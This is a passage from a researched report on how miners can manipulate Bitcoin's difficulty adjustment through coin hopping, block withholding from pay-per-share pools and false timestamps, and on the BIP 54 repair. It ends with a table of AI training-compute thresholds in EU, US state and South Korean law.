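Doger and Ulukus also calculated that miners who stay on Bitcoin gain exactly as much from the hopping, per unit of hash power, as the hopper does. In the example, both gain an extra 2.8 days' worth of normal income every 28.7 days. Doger and Ulukus expect the higher income to attract more miners to Bitcoin, which would bring earnings back down.

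Király and Lomoschitz (2018), in *Profitability of the coin-hopping strategy*, reached a different result for loyal miners. They simulated two coins that both use Bitcoin's slow rule, and a hopper that always mines the more profitable one. The hopper's profit per unit of hash power peaked at about 5% above normal, when it had around 12% of the combined hash power. Loyal miners on both coins lost. When the hopper had 30%, all three groups earned less than normal.

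The two studies use different baselines. Doger and Ulukus compare hopping with always mining Bitcoin, so when the hopper leaves, the other miners get more blocks. Király and Lomoschitz compare it with keeping the hopper's machines divided equally between the coins. In their model, loyal miners don't get those extra blocks, and the hopper takes a large share of the blocks whenever mining is easy.

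The assumption that Bitcoin Cash pays the same after the hopper arrives is hard to defend. *Unstable Throughput* put Bitcoin Cash's hash power at about 3% of Bitcoin's in 2020. If a miner with 20% of Bitcoin's hash power moved there, it would be sharing a much smaller reward, and once difficulty had adjusted it would earn only about 13% of its normal income. Even a miner with 1% would earn a quarter less than normal, in exchange for a 1% improvement when it returned to Bitcoin. The published profits therefore apply when the second coin is so large, or adjusts its difficulty so slowly, that the hopper's arrival doesn't reduce its own earnings.

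### Bitcoin Cash's emergency rule

In the best-documented cases of hopping between coins, miners mainly took advantage of the smaller coin's difficulty rather than Bitcoin's. Bitcoin Cash began on 1 August 2017 as a copy of Bitcoin's chain with different rules. Its developers could not know how many miners would support it, and Bitcoin's difficulty rule reacts slowly when most miners leave. A new coin that kept Bitcoin's difficulty but had only a twentieth of Bitcoin's hash power would take 280 days to finish its first epoch.

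Bitcoin Cash's developers kept Bitcoin's two-week rule and added an emergency one, set out in Bitcoin Cash Node's *UAHF Technical Specification* (2017). Whenever six blocks took 12 hours or more, difficulty fell by 20%. The software compared median block times so that one unusual time would not trigger a cut. The stated aim was to keep the chain viable if hash power suddenly dropped.

The emergency rule could only lower difficulty, so any increase had to wait for the ordinary reset after 2,016 blocks. Király and Lomoschitz describe the cycle that followed. After several cuts, Bitcoin Cash was much cheaper to mine than Bitcoin, so miners rushed in and mined the 2,016 blocks very quickly. The ordinary reset then raised difficulty, and some miners went back to Bitcoin. Over the whole cycle, blocks arrived much faster than intended, so the supply of new coins grew too quickly.

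The rule also let miners lower difficulty far faster by staying away than they can on Bitcoin. A miner with a fifth of Bitcoin's hash power has to stay away for 17.5 days to lower difficulty by 20%. On Bitcoin Cash, 12 hours with very few blocks was enough for a cut of the same size, and further slow periods brought further cuts.

Developers recognized the problem within weeks. In an exchange on 25 August, included in Zander's *Difficulty adjustment* (2017), one developer wrote that the emergency rule had been important in getting the coin started but that the lack of a counterbalance was causing serious problems, and Zander agreed. *Bitcoin vs. Bitcoin Cash* (2019), which calls the switching "fickle mining", used the records of two pools, ViaBTC and BTC.com, to trace movements of hash power between the coins. Members of both pools could change coins by clicking a button.

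### What faster rules changed

On 13 November 2017, Bitcoin Cash replaced the emergency rule. According to Bitcoin Cash Node's *November 13th Bitcoin Cash Hardfork Technical Details* (2017), the new rule recalculated difficulty at every block from the work and time of roughly the last 144 blocks, about a day's worth. Difficulty could now rise as readily as it fell, and miners could no longer exploit a run of 2,016 low-difficulty blocks. Three days later, BitMEX's *The implications for Bitcoin of the new bitcoin cash difficulty adjustment* (2017) pointed out that Bitcoin now recovered more slowly than Bitcoin Cash when miners switched coins.

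Switching continued on a daily cycle. The new rule gave every block in its window equal weight and dropped each one after 144 more blocks. When miners rushed in, a burst of fast blocks raised difficulty and the miners left. About a day later the burst dropped out of the window, difficulty fell, and they returned. *Unstable Throughput* found this pattern in the data, where the time a block took was correlated with the time taken by the block 144 places earlier. Hours with either many blocks or none were more common on Bitcoin Cash than on Bitcoin. Bitcoin did not have this cycle, partly because the switching miners' hash power was small compared with its total.

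freetrader, Toomim and colleagues (2020), in *2020-NOV-15 ASERT Difficulty Adjustment Algorithm (aserti3-2d)*, wrote that these swings rewarded switching and discouraged steady mining. They proposed a rule with no window, which Bitcoin Cash Node (2020) lists among the changes for the upgrade of 15 November 2020. It compares the chain's age with the number of blocks it should have by then:

new difficulty = starting difficulty × 2^((scheduled time − actual time) ÷ 2 days)

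Difficulty halves for every two days the chain is behind schedule and doubles for every two days it is ahead. If a fifth of the miners left, difficulty would fall by 20% by the time the chain was about 15.5 hours late. If they came back, difficulty would rise again as the chain caught up, so they could not count on a full epoch of easy mining.

In simulations by freetrader and colleagues, this type of rule performed best at keeping blocks on time and reducing the advantage of switching. They said they aimed to reduce, not eliminate, the difference in profit between steady and switching miners. *Bitcoin vs. Bitcoin Cash* argues that fickle mining can occur under any difficulty adjustment. A faster rule shortens the period in which difficulty is out of date, but it still relies on past blocks and cannot stop miners from moving when the price of one coin changes.

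### The falls of 2026

On 7 February 2026, Bitcoin's difficulty fell by 11.16%, the largest drop since 2021. TheEnergyMag's *Bitcoin Mining Difficulty Set for Biggest Drop Since 2021 China Ban*, published about two hours before the reset, attributed the expected drop to a winter storm in the United States, which had at one point forced as much as 40% of the network's hash power offline, and to bitcoin's price falling below $70,000. About two weeks later, difficulty rose by 15%.

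A smart miner could have produced nearly the same figures. If a miner with 11.16% of the hash power switched off for one epoch and returned for the next, difficulty would fall by 11.16% and then rise by 12.6%. Miners could also have had mixed motives. TheEnergyMag reported that even some of the most efficient listed companies were close to breaking even, so a miner asked to stop during the storm might have had little reason to object or to restart quickly.

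Longer declines are also hard to interpret. In mid-2026, difficulty was lower than a year earlier for only the second time in Bitcoin's history, according to *Bitcoin Difficulty Is Down Year Over Year for the Second Time Ever* (Harper and Farahani, 2026). The first time was in 2021, after China banned mining. Harper and Farahani, who work for a company that sells services to miners, found no single cause for the 2026 decline. They point to factors including low mining income, the move to AI, the war in Iran, and miners in Texas reducing their power use.

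Miners that switch to AI resemble coin hoppers in that they leave Bitcoin to earn more elsewhere, and their departure lowers difficulty for the remaining miners. They reuse their sites and electricity but not their machines, since Bitcoin's specialized chips cannot run AI. *Where AI meets blockchain* (Wu, 2026) estimates that 11 listed mining companies have committed about 2,700 megawatts to AI, enough to have supported 10–16% of Bitcoin's hash power. Unlike a coin hopper's machines, these sites will not return after one epoch. Hut 8, for example, leased a campus in Louisiana for 15 years.

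Wu reports that average hash power in the first quarter of 2026 was about 8% below the previous quarter, and says there are probably several causes. No public source tracks how much mining capacity has moved to AI in total. In 2019, Fiat and colleagues listed a related question as unsolved, namely how to tell from mining data whether miners are varying their effort strategically. A miner that alternated for many epochs might leave a regular pattern, but a single reset isn't enough to show it.

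## Withholding blocks from a pool that pays for every share

A member of a mining pool that pays for every share can lower Bitcoin's difficulty without switching machines off and losing an epoch's income, or finding a second coin to mine that pays about as well. The member submits its ordinary shares but withholds the rare ones that are valid blocks. The pool keeps paying the member, while the network receives fewer blocks and lowers the difficulty. Doger and Ulukus (2026) proved in *All-out Attack* that the member profits from this after the first reset and that the pool's operator bears the loss.

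### Pay-per-share pools

A pay-per-share operator pays the expected value of each share, minus a fee, whether or not the pool finds any blocks. A common variant, full pay-per-share, adds an average amount for transaction fees.

The operator therefore needs savings to get through unlucky periods. Rosenfeld calculated how much it must hold to keep its risk of ever going bankrupt below a chosen level:

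reserve = block reward × ln(1 ÷ risk) ÷ (2 × fee)

If the block reward is 3.125 bitcoins and the fee is 2.5%, a pool needs a reserve of about 430 bitcoins to keep its risk of bankruptcy to one in a thousand. The formula covers only bad luck and assumes that members submit every block they find.

Hashrate Index's *Bitcoin Mining Pools Comparison* showed in mid-2026 that Foundry USA, AntPool and SpiderPool, which all use full pay-per-share, had found 58% of recent blocks. Spark's *Bitcoin Mining Pool Comparison* lists fees of 2.5% for AntPool and 4% for F2Pool.

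### Income before and after the first reset

A member can compare a share's hash with the network's target to see whether the share is also a valid block. The member can't claim the block reward, because the block lists the operator as the recipient, and changing the recipient would change the hash. If the member withholds the block, it loses only what the pool would have paid for that one share.

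Doger and Ulukus consider a miner who has a fraction α of the network's hash power and puts all of it into a pool whose other members have a fraction β. In one of their examples, α is 0.1 and β is 0.2. The table applies their formulas to this example, with a subsidy of 3.125 bitcoins per block, or 6,300 bitcoins per epoch. It leaves out pool fees and transaction fees and assumes total hash power stays the same.

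| Income in bitcoins | Honest mining, 14 days | Honest mining, 15.6 days | First epoch of withholding, 15.6 days | Each later epoch, 14 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withholding miner (10%) | 630 | 700 | 700 | 700 |
| Pool's other members (20%) | 1,260 | 1,400 | 1,400 | 1,400 |
| Miners outside the pool (70%) | 4,410 | 4,900 | 4,900 | 4,900 |
| Pool operator | 0 | 0 | −700 | −700 |
| Total | 6,300 | 7,000 | 6,300 | 6,300 |

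The first epoch takes 15.6 days, as it would if the withholding miner had switched its machines off. Difficulty hasn't changed yet, so the miner earns its normal daily income, minus the payments for the shares it keeps back. If it normally sends in one share a second, those payments total about 0.12 bitcoins over the epoch. By comparison, the selfish pool in the earlier example lost 169 block rewards, or 528 bitcoins, before its first reset.

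The operator fares much worse. It collects 1,400 bitcoins from the blocks that the other members find and owes them all of it for their shares, so it has to pay the withholding miner another 700 bitcoins out of its own funds.

At the reset, difficulty falls by 10% and epochs go back to 14 days. The withholding miner now earns in 14 days what used to take 15.6. Its income per epoch rises by 11%, from α to α ÷ (1 − α), or from 0.1 to 0.111 of the epoch's total rewards. This equals the most that selfish mining can earn when γ is 1. The pool may keep share difficulty the same and pay 11% more per share, or lower it so that members find 11% more shares at the old price. The miner's income is practically the same either way.

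Every other miner also earns 11% more per machine. In each later epoch the withholding miner gains 70 bitcoins, the pool's other members gain 140 and the miners outside it gain 490. These gains total 700 bitcoins, or 0.111 of the epoch's rewards, which is exactly what the operator loses. The withholding miner receives only a tenth of the operator's loss and gains no advantage over its competitors. Any miner would earn just as much per machine if somebody else withheld the blocks and took the risk.

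Doger and Ulukus call the strategy an all-out attack because the miner gains most by putting all its machines into the pool. Before fees, a machine earns almost the same whether it mines honestly outside the pool or withholds blocks inside it. But only withheld blocks lower the difficulty, so each machine left outside the pool reduces the gain.

They checked the formulas with 1,000 simulated runs for each example, using epochs of 2,016 blocks and random arrival times for blocks and shares. The average results closely matched the formulas for a miner with 10% of the hash power and for one with 5%, whose income rises by 5.3%. The simulation is good evidence that the algebra is right, but it uses the same assumptions as the proof, so it can't show how a real operator would react.

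Pool fees, which solo miners don't pay, reduce the profit from withholding. Doger and Ulukus find that withholding beats solo mining only if α is larger than the pool's fee, roughly. With a fee of 2.5%, a miner with 10% of the hash power earns 0.975 ÷ 0.9 = 1.083 times its solo income, a gain of 8.3%. A miner with 1% earns 0.975 ÷ 0.99 = 0.985 times its solo income, a loss of 1.5%. Many small miners would pay the fee anyway to avoid the long waits of solo mining. Compared with mining honestly in the same pool, the miner with 1% still gains by withholding, but only about 1%.

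### Two measurements of the same work

The profit arises because the pool measures a miner's work by counting shares, while the network counts only published blocks. The two measurements agree on average as long as everyone is honest. When a member withholds blocks, the pool still measures that member's full hash power, but the network measures none of it.

The network's measurement also determines the price the pool pays. Leaving out the fee, a pay-per-share pool in effect pays this much for each guess:

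pay per guess = block reward ÷ (difficulty × 2^32)

The payout formula includes difficulty but not the number of blocks the miner hands over. Difficulty falls when fewer blocks reach the chain, so after the reset the pool pays the withholding miner more per guess for the same number of guesses. The operator loses money because it pays its members for shares but earns its income from blocks.

Grunspan and Pérez-Marco's proof that withholding can't be profitable at constant difficulty doesn't cover a miner who is paid for shares. Before the reset, withholding still earns such a miner no more than honest mining would, but the shortfall is almost zero, so the miner has practically no loss to recover when difficulty falls. Grunspan and Pérez-Marco's proposal to count discarded blocks wouldn't prevent the profit, because other miners can't report a block they never see.

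Withholding also lowers public estimates of a pool's size, because analysts usually base them on the blocks the pool finds, as b10c's *Bitcoin Mining Centralization in 2025* does. In the example, the pool has 30% of the network's hash power, including the withholding miner's, but this method would put it at 22%.

The size of the profit depends on how far difficulty falls, and its timing depends on how soon difficulty falls. Doger and Ulukus expect withholding to be at least as effective on currencies that adjust difficulty faster than Bitcoin, because the miner would gain sooner. Faster adjustment partly remedied coin hopping because difficulty rises again soon after a hopper returns. But under withholding, difficulty stays low because the miner's hash power never returns to the network's count.

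### Why earlier studies found no gain

Rosenfeld described this behavior in 2011 and called it sabotage. He concluded that it harms a pay-per-share operator without directly benefiting the attacker. In his formula, the operator's average profit per share, as a fraction of the share's value, is the fee minus the attacker's fraction of the pool's hash power. In the example, the attacker supplies a third of the hash power, so an operator charging a 2.5% fee loses, on average, about 31% of each share's value. Rosenfeld warned that this could bankrupt a pool.

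In *Incentive Compatibility of Bitcoin Mining Pool Reward Functions*, Schrijvers, Bonneau and colleagues (2016) called a payment scheme incentive compatible if every miner does best by reporting blocks immediately. In their model, a miner who finds a block can report it at once or wait until the pool has received more shares. They proved that if waiting for one more share is never profitable, waiting for several isn't either. They also found that under pay-per-share, what a miner gains by waiting for one share exactly equals what it loses by delaying the next round.

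They therefore classed pay-per-share as incentive compatible. The equality means that the miner neither gains nor loses by delaying a block, so a small outside benefit would be enough to change its choice. Schrijvers and colleagues, like Rosenfeld, treated difficulty as a constant, and so left out the benefit that Doger and Ulukus later found. Both earlier results are correct for the first epoch, when the withholding miner gains nothing, but fail after the difficulty reset.

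### Pools that pay only when they find a block

Most research on block withholding concerns pools that divide each reward among their members after finding a block. In such a pool, withheld blocks reduce everyone's pay, including the attacker's. Rosenfeld found that each member loses a fraction of its income equal to the attacker's fraction of the pool's hash power.

*On Subversive Miner Strategies and Block Withholding Attack in Bitcoin Digital Currency* (Courtois and Bahack, 2014) was the first paper to show that a miner could nevertheless profit by withholding blocks with only some of its machines. In its example, a group has 20% of the network's hash power. Half of the group's machines mine honestly on their own, and the other half join the remaining pools and withhold blocks. Those pools then find 80 blocks for every 90 that their hash power should produce. The machines mining on their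 own don't share this loss, so they earn 12.5% more than the machines in the pools. Across all its machines, the group earns about 6% more than an honest pool member with the same equipment.

The group's gain over honest mining is smaller, about 4.9% after the reset according to the formula Doger and Ulukus use for such pools, because the group's machines inside the pools earn less than before. Courtois and Bahack also concluded that an even split is always best. *The Miner's Dilemma* (2014) reached different figures and attributed the difference to strong approximations in Courtois and Bahack's calculation, including in how they treated the withholding machines' effect on a pool's revenue.

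In the formula, the gain also depends heavily on how the pool pays its members. A miner with 10% of the hash power, withholding blocks from a single pool whose other members have 20%, can gain at most about half a percent if the pool pays only for blocks, but up to 11% if it pays for every share. The gain is smaller in the first case because the miner shares the loss with the other members, while a pay-per-share operator pays the miner in full.

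Later researchers refined the strategy for pools that pay only for blocks. In fork after withholding, the miner keeps a block secret until someone outside the pool finds one, then releases it to compete for the same place on the chain. In power adjusting withholding, the miner, while holding a block, also changes how much hash power it gives the pool. Doger and Ulukus (*Temporary Power Adjusting Withholding Attack*, 2026) added a time limit, after which the miner releases the block even if nobody else has found one. They calculated that for most sizes of miner and pool, this version increases the miner's income by at least 1% within two weeks, before difficulty has changed.

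That early profit comes from the other members of the pool, because the miner can build up a larger claim on the reward while it holds a block. A miner can therefore profit from some kinds of withholding without a difficulty adjustment. The refinements don't help the miner under pay-per-share, where the price of a share doesn't depend on when the pool finds a block. Releasing a block could even raise the difficulty and reduce the miner's income.

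A pool can also use some of its own machines to withhold blocks from a rival pool. *The Miner's Dilemma* analyzes pools that do this to each other. Doger and Ulukus explain in their 2025 study that both pools then earn less than if neither had attacked. They also found that under power-adjusting withholding, honest miners outside the target pool often gain more per unit of hash power than the attacker does.

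### The Eligius case

The best-known suspected case is from June 2014. Courtois and Bahack cite a report that the Eligius pool had lost about 300 bitcoins, the reward for 12 blocks at the time, because someone was withholding blocks. The pool noticed and stopped 200 bitcoins in payouts to the suspects, who then threatened to offer a 200-bitcoin bounty for hacking it. Courtois and Bahack believed the attackers were seeking a profit, possibly with the method the two researchers had described.

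Others in the industry doubted that it was an attack. Hansen (2015), who ran the Bitminter pool, wrote in a developers' discussion titled *We need to fix the block withholding attack* that the miner was believed to have written its own software and that the withholding was a bug. In the same discussion, the developer Todd (2015) recalled that people had generally blamed faulty hardware, though nobody could rule out an attack. Todd added that other pools had had problems with block withholding but had not disclosed them.

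The case shows that withheld blocks can cost a pool a lot of money. It is weak evidence for the 2026 result, because the miner's motive is unknown and, by Courtois and Bahack's account, the pool's honest members bore the loss rather than its operator. They also mention a suspected case from late 2013, in which an intermediary reportedly sent the 50BTC pool every share except the winning ones.

Pool operators took the danger seriously. In December 2015, Todd reported on a workshop in Hong Kong whose participants represented a large majority of Bitcoin's hash power. Pools there said people had threatened them with block withholding. Such threats don't depend on the difficulty adjustment, because the damage to the pool is enough to make them credible.

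### Detection and defenses

In the example, the pool's members submit shares that would be expected to yield 672 blocks per epoch, but the pool finds only 448. Luck would typically move the result by about 26 blocks, so a shortfall of 224 is far more than bad luck would usually cause. The operator could see this by the end of the first epoch, before the withholding miner has made any profit. A smaller miner would be harder to detect this way. If the miner had 1% of the network's hash power, the shortfall would be about 20 blocks in 428, which could easily be chance.

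A pool can't determine the cause of a shortfall from the shortfall alone, as the Eligius case illustrates. Rosenfeld described a "pop quiz", in which the pool occasionally gives members work with a known solution and flags those who fail to return it. He considered the test unreliable because it could miss dishonest members and flag honest ones.

He preferred a change to Bitcoin itself that would prevent members from recognizing valid blocks. Rosenfeld's proposal, called oblivious shares, splits the test for a valid block into two parts:

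1. The operator chooses a secret number and puts its hash into the block header.
2. A member looks for a header whose hash meets an easy target, and sends it in as a share.
3. The operator combines the share's hash with the secret number and hashes the result. The share is a valid block only if this second hash meets a harder target.

The member doesn't know the secret number, so it can't carry out the last step. It could withhold blocks only by withholding shares at random, and the pool would then pay it less. Shares and blocks would again measure the same work. But the change would alter what counts as a valid block, so all nodes would have to adopt it in an upgrade known as a hard fork. Todd supported a similar two-stage design and acknowledged that it would need a hard fork.

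Pools can also be more selective about whom they admit. Courtois and Bahack recommended accepting only people the operator knows and trusts, and closing a pool that earns less than its work should bring in. Todd expected large pools to rely on identity checks, the legal system, and statistical tests that only they could run effectively. This would make it harder for small miners to find a pool without giving up their privacy, and Todd saw it as a threat to Bitcoin's decentralization. Eyal and Sirer had argued that withholding could be healthy for Bitcoin because small pools could use it against large ones. Todd dismissed this as academic, since large pools can defend themselves better.

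An operator could instead return to paying members only when the pool finds a block. The withholding miner would then share the loss, but so would every honest member, and they would all lose the steady income that made pay-per-share popular. Doger and Ulukus call for pools to detect withholding better and for payment schemes that account for the difficulty adjustment, but they leave the design of both to future research.

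The result is theoretical because it assumes that the operator keeps paying. In the example, even with a 2.5% fee, the operator would lose about 42 bitcoins a day in the first epoch. The reserve of 430 bitcoins from Rosenfeld's formula would last about ten days, so a pool with only that much would run out of money before the first reset, and the miner would have gained nothing. A large operator may have much larger reserves, but it would also have more reason to investigate.

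The calculation also holds total hash power constant, but the higher income would probably attract more machines and push difficulty back up, as with selfish mining and coin hopping.

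## Block timestamps, the figure that miners report themselves

Miners can also lower Bitcoin's difficulty without wasting any computation, because they write the block timestamps themselves. The difficulty adjustment uses the timestamps from the first and last blocks of each epoch, and false ones can make an epoch look longer than it was.

Law, Erol and Tseng (2023) point out in *Longest-chain Attacks* that the difficulty rule uses the time between blocks as a proxy for hash power, and the times miners report as a proxy for the real ones. Miners can exploit the first proxy by wasting work and the second by reporting false timestamps.

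After a waste-induced reset, blocks return to one every ten minutes, so the network issues new coins at the intended rate. False timestamps instead make the chain look slow when it isn't, so difficulty falls too far, blocks arrive early, and miners collect coins scheduled for later years. In *BIP 54*, a proposal to fix the flaw, Poinsot and Corallo (2024) call this stealing from future miners.

### The two checks on a timestamp

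Nodes accept a block only if its timestamp passes two checks:

- It must be later than the median, or middle value, of the timestamps in the previous eleven blocks.
- It must be no more than two hours ahead of the present time, which a node estimated in January 2023 from the clocks of the nodes it was connected to, according to Law and colleagues.

The limits are loose because honest timestamps are inexact. Computers' clocks differ, and some mining equipment changes the timestamp slightly to get a new header to hash. A block can even have an earlier timestamp than the block before it.

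At the normal pace, the median of the last eleven timestamps is about an hour old. A single dishonest miner can therefore enter a time up to about an hour too early or two hours too late. An epoch lasts 336 hours, so a two-hour error changes its measured length by only 0.6%.

The first check compares a timestamp only with what other miners wrote, while the second compares it with clocks outside the chain. As long as most miners are honest, the median stays close to the real time. But miners with most of the hash power write most of the eleven timestamps and can hold the median back, so the first check no longer restrains them. The outside clocks aren't perfectly safe either. *Coinbugs* (2021), a catalog of common flaws in blockchain software, mentions "time jacking", which relies on nodes being able to influence each other's clocks.

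Using more reports would reduce the error. *StrongChain* (2019) proposes a blockchain in which a block's time is a weighted average of timestamps from several headers. In 10,000 simulated runs, an attacker found the block and falsified all of its own timestamps. The result was about 2,000 seconds more accurate than Bitcoin's when the attacker's times were too early, and averaging moved the result 2,000 to 3,500 seconds toward the correct time when they were too late.

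A two-hour error matters much more under a faster difficulty rule, since it is a twelfth of a one-day window and twelve times the normal interval between two Bitcoin blocks. Law and colleagues modeled a currency that resets difficulty after every block, and an attacker who secretly builds a replacement chain from two blocks behind. If the attacker has to report times truthfully, the difficulty of its chain rises as it mines faster, and the attacker needs at least 7.5 times the honest miners' hash power to overtake them. This figure doesn't apply to Bitcoin, because the longer chain wins in the model, whereas Bitcoin's nodes compare the total work in each chain. Law and colleagues conclude that chains are much more vulnerable if they adjust difficulty often relative to the leeway miners have in reporting time.

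The faster rules that make coin hopping less profitable therefore need stricter treatment of timestamps. *Timestamp Manipulation* (2025) studies blockchains whose difficulty responds to the time reported in a single block. It recommends setting upper and lower limits on the time difference the formula accepts, using the median or average of several blocks, and capping how far difficulty can fall at once. The cap would also make difficulty respond more slowly to a real loss of hash power.

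### The interval that no epoch counts

The time warp flaw comes from how Bitcoin divides the chain into epochs. The software measures each epoch from its first block to its last, so neither measurement includes the interval between the last block of one epoch and the first block of the next. That interval normally lasts about ten minutes, so leaving it out makes almost no difference. But the software never compares the timestamps on either side of it, so an inconsistency between them has no effect on difficulty.

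Suppose two epochs each really last 14 days. The last block of the first epoch has a timestamp two hours too late, and all other timestamps are correct. The table compares Bitcoin's measurements, to the nearest hour, with those of a rule that starts each epoch's clock at the last block of the previous epoch.

| | Bitcoin's rule | Rule with a shared block |
|---|---|---|
| First epoch | 14 days 2 hours | 14 days 2 hours |
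| Second epoch | 14 days | 13 days 22 hours |
| Total | 28 days 2 hours | 28 days |

Consecutive epochs in Bitcoin don't share a block, so the extra two hours that a miner adds to one epoch remain in the total. The timestamps jump back by almost two hours between the epochs, which the median check allows. If the epochs shared a block, any time added to one would come off the next, and the total would be right.

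One such error is nearly harmless. Difficulty is 0.6% too low for an epoch, blocks arrive slightly early, and the next reset raises the difficulty again. To have a large effect, the inconsistency must grow from epoch to epoch, which the median check prevents unless the miners involved have most of the hash power. Bitcoin Optech adds that a smaller group might succeed if it could influence other miners' blocks, for example through selfish mining.

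The time warp flaw is easy to confuse with an old programming error, which times 2,015 intervals against a target for 2,016. ForkLog's *Zero-Day Flaw Discovered in Bitcoin Mining Mechanism*, which reports an explanation by the researcher Loïc Morel, says the error makes difficulty about 0.05% too high. An average block therefore takes about 0.3 seconds longer than intended. Changing the target to 2,015 intervals would correct the average but leave the time warp flaw in place. Developers were already asking for solutions to the time warp flaw in 2018, so it is not a recent discovery, despite ForkLog's headline.

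### What a majority could do

Poinsot and Corallo write that miners with a majority could reduce difficulty to its minimum within 38 days. According to Bitcoin Optech, the miners could then produce up to six blocks a second. It estimates that they would need about a month of publicly visible preparation and another month to collect all the bitcoins still to be issued, worth about $91 billion in April 2024.

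They would probably never realize that value. Many nodes could not keep up with so many blocks, and miners would struggle to agree on a single chain, so payments would become unreliable. Some bitcoins are also locked until the median timestamp reaches a certain date. During the attack the median would advance very slowly, so their owners might have to wait far longer than expected.

Miners who own expensive equipment have little reason to destroy the currency it earns. Poinsot and Corallo are also concerned about a milder version, in which miners speed up blocks slightly. This would make room for more transactions and lower fees, so short-sighted users might support it. A 2018 proposal called forward blocks would have used the flaw deliberately to increase Bitcoin's capacity, though Bitcoin Optech knows of no further work on it.

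A group with most of the hash power can already do serious damage, such as spending the same coins twice. With the time warp flaw, it could also collect rewards faster than the schedule allows. That makes miners' incentives harder to predict, which Poinsot and Corallo give as another reason for fixing it.

### False timestamps in practice

Nobody has exploited the flaw on Bitcoin's main network, according to Spark's *Great Consensus Cleanup*. Spark has products to sell, but the claim is plausible because anyone with a copy of the chain could see the false timestamps.

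In 2018, attackers used false timestamps against Verge, a smaller currency than Bitcoin, and *Coinbugs* cites the case as a successful time-based attack. The case is evidence that false timestamps can defeat a difficulty adjustment in practice. It isn't a good guide to how likely an attack on Bitcoin is, because Verge used a different difficulty rule, and miners attacking Bitcoin would need a majority of a much larger network and would have to sustain the attack in public view for several weeks.

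Developers have also learned from testnet4, a test network whose coins have no value. Its time warp fix lets the first block of an epoch have a timestamp at most ten minutes earlier than that of the last block of the previous epoch. Testnet4 also has an exception that makes some blocks easier to mine, and people who abused it pushed timestamps into the future. This revealed that some mining pools' software could produce blocks that break the ten-minute limit, and the developers worried that pools might be running similar software on the main network.

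### The repair in BIP 54

BIP 54 is a Bitcoin Improvement Proposal, the usual format for suggesting changes to Bitcoin. It adds two rules on timestamps:

- The first block of an epoch may be at most two hours earlier than the last block of the previous epoch.
- The last block of an epoch may not be earlier than its first block.

The first rule adds the missing comparison between the end of one epoch and the start of the next. If miners exaggerate the time at the end of an epoch, the next epoch has to begin at nearly the same exaggerated time and will look shorter. Bitcoin Magazine's *The Core Issue Consensus Cleanup* explains that the second rule closes a related loophole, which the developers Zawy and Mark "Murch" Erhardt found while reviewing the proposal. At present, an epoch's measured length can be negative. The software limits how far difficulty can rise in one reset, so it would treat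 such an epoch as if it had lasted three and a half days.

The two-hour allowance is a compromise. Without any allowance, a malicious miner could date the last block of an epoch two hours ahead and prevent some competitors from mining the next one, according to the developers' discussion *Timewarp attack 600 second grace period*. An earlier version of the proposal allowed ten minutes, as testnet4 does, but Poinsot and Corallo chose two hours as a precaution after the problems there. They calculate that during an attack, the average interval between blocks would be only about 2.2 seconds shorter with the two-hour allowance than with the ten-minute one.

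Both rules only restrict which blocks are valid, so older software still accepts every block that satisfies them. This kind of upgrade is called a soft fork. Measuring epochs from a shared block would also close the gap, but older nodes would calculate a different difficulty, so that change would need a hard fork.

Corallo first proposed the repair in 2019, and Poinsot later revived it. In February 2026, Poinsot announced in *BIP 54 active on Bitcoin Inquisition* that the rules were in force on a network for testing proposed changes. On 22 May, Poinsot, posting as darosior, declared the proposal finished in *BIP 54: progress to Complete*. Some developers objected that the proposal still didn't specify how or when the rules would take effect.

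In July, Poinsot submitted code for Bitcoin's main software in *Implement BIP 54 (Consensus Cleanup) without mainnet activation* (2026). Its tests simulate both timestamp attacks and confirm that the new rules block them. The code enabled the rules only on a local test network, and reviewers were still examining it in mid-November.

Miners have begun to prepare for BIP 54. In July, 42.2% of them were using a block format compatible with another part of the proposal, according to Bitcoin Park's *TUESDAY, JUL28*, although this was not a formal vote. Basis Desk's *Bitcoin Devs Explore TCP Hole Punching, BIP-54 Timeline* (2026), a machine-written summary of a Bitcoin Optech newsletter, reports that developer Antoine Riard considers activation in the second half of 2027 realistic if developers agree. Corallo gives BIP 54 an 80% chance of being Bitcoin's next soft fork, according to Basis Desk's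 *Bitcoin BIP-54 Consensus Cleanup Soft Fork Plan* (2026), but Corallo is a co-author and not a neutral source.

The main dispute over BIP 54 is about its ban on transactions of exactly 64 bytes, which can be mistaken for part of the structure that summarizes a block's transactions. Critics want to keep such transactions because they might be useful. Bitcoin Optech (2026) describes an alternative from Jeremy Rubin that would reject only blocks containing the dangerous pattern. Poinsot, in *Addressing remaining points on BIP 54*, concedes that the ban is inelegant but considers it the least bad solution. BIP 54 combines the ban with the timestamp repair and two others because each soft fork takes a great deal of effort, whatever its size. Disagreement over the ban could therefore delay the timestamp repair.

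Bitcoin Optech's *Consensus cleanup soft fork* lists one longer-term concern that developers have raised about the timestamp rules. The timestamp field in a block header will run out of room in 2106. One idea for keeping the chain going would need only a soft fork, but it depends on the time warp flaw. A possible compromise is to let the fix for that flaw expire at a certain block.

### How far comparison limits the error

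Bitcoin's nodes can't verify when a miner found a block, but they can still use the reported time because they check it against other miners' reports and clocks outside the chain. As long as most miners are honest, these checks limit the error from a false timestamp to an hour or two in a two-week epoch. A serious error is possible at the boundary between epochs, because the difficulty rule doesn't compare the last timestamp of one epoch with the first timestamp of the next.

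BIP 54 adds that comparison without making any single timestamp more accurate. Even miners with a majority could then speed up the chain only by a limited amount. Basis Desk reports that the developer Pieter Wuille has written computer-checked proofs of how long the chain could become under the proposed limits. Such limits are possible because competing miners contribute to a sequence of blocks, whereas a developer's report of training compute is usually not part of any such sequence.

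## How AI compute rules obtain and use their figures

The European Union, South Korea and three US states have passed laws that place duties on developers of AI models trained with more than a set amount of compute. In every case, the developer itself works out whether a model is above the threshold. The table shows the rules as of December 2026 and Executive Order 14110, a US federal order from October 2023 that President Trump revoked in January 2025.

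| Rule | Threshold in operations | What counts toward it | Main duties above it | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, enforceable for these models since August 2026 | 10^25 | All compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, with exceptions | Notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents | European Commission |
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | 10^26 | The original training run and later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes | Publish a report on the model and report safety incidents; large developers also publish a safety framework | State legislature |
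| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | 10^26 | Much as in California | Much as in California | State legislature |
| Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027 | 10^26 | Much as in California | Much as in California, plus yearly independent audits of large developers | State legislature |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026 | 10^26 | Total training compute | Assess and reduce risks, monitor incidents, report to the science ministry | Government, by decree |
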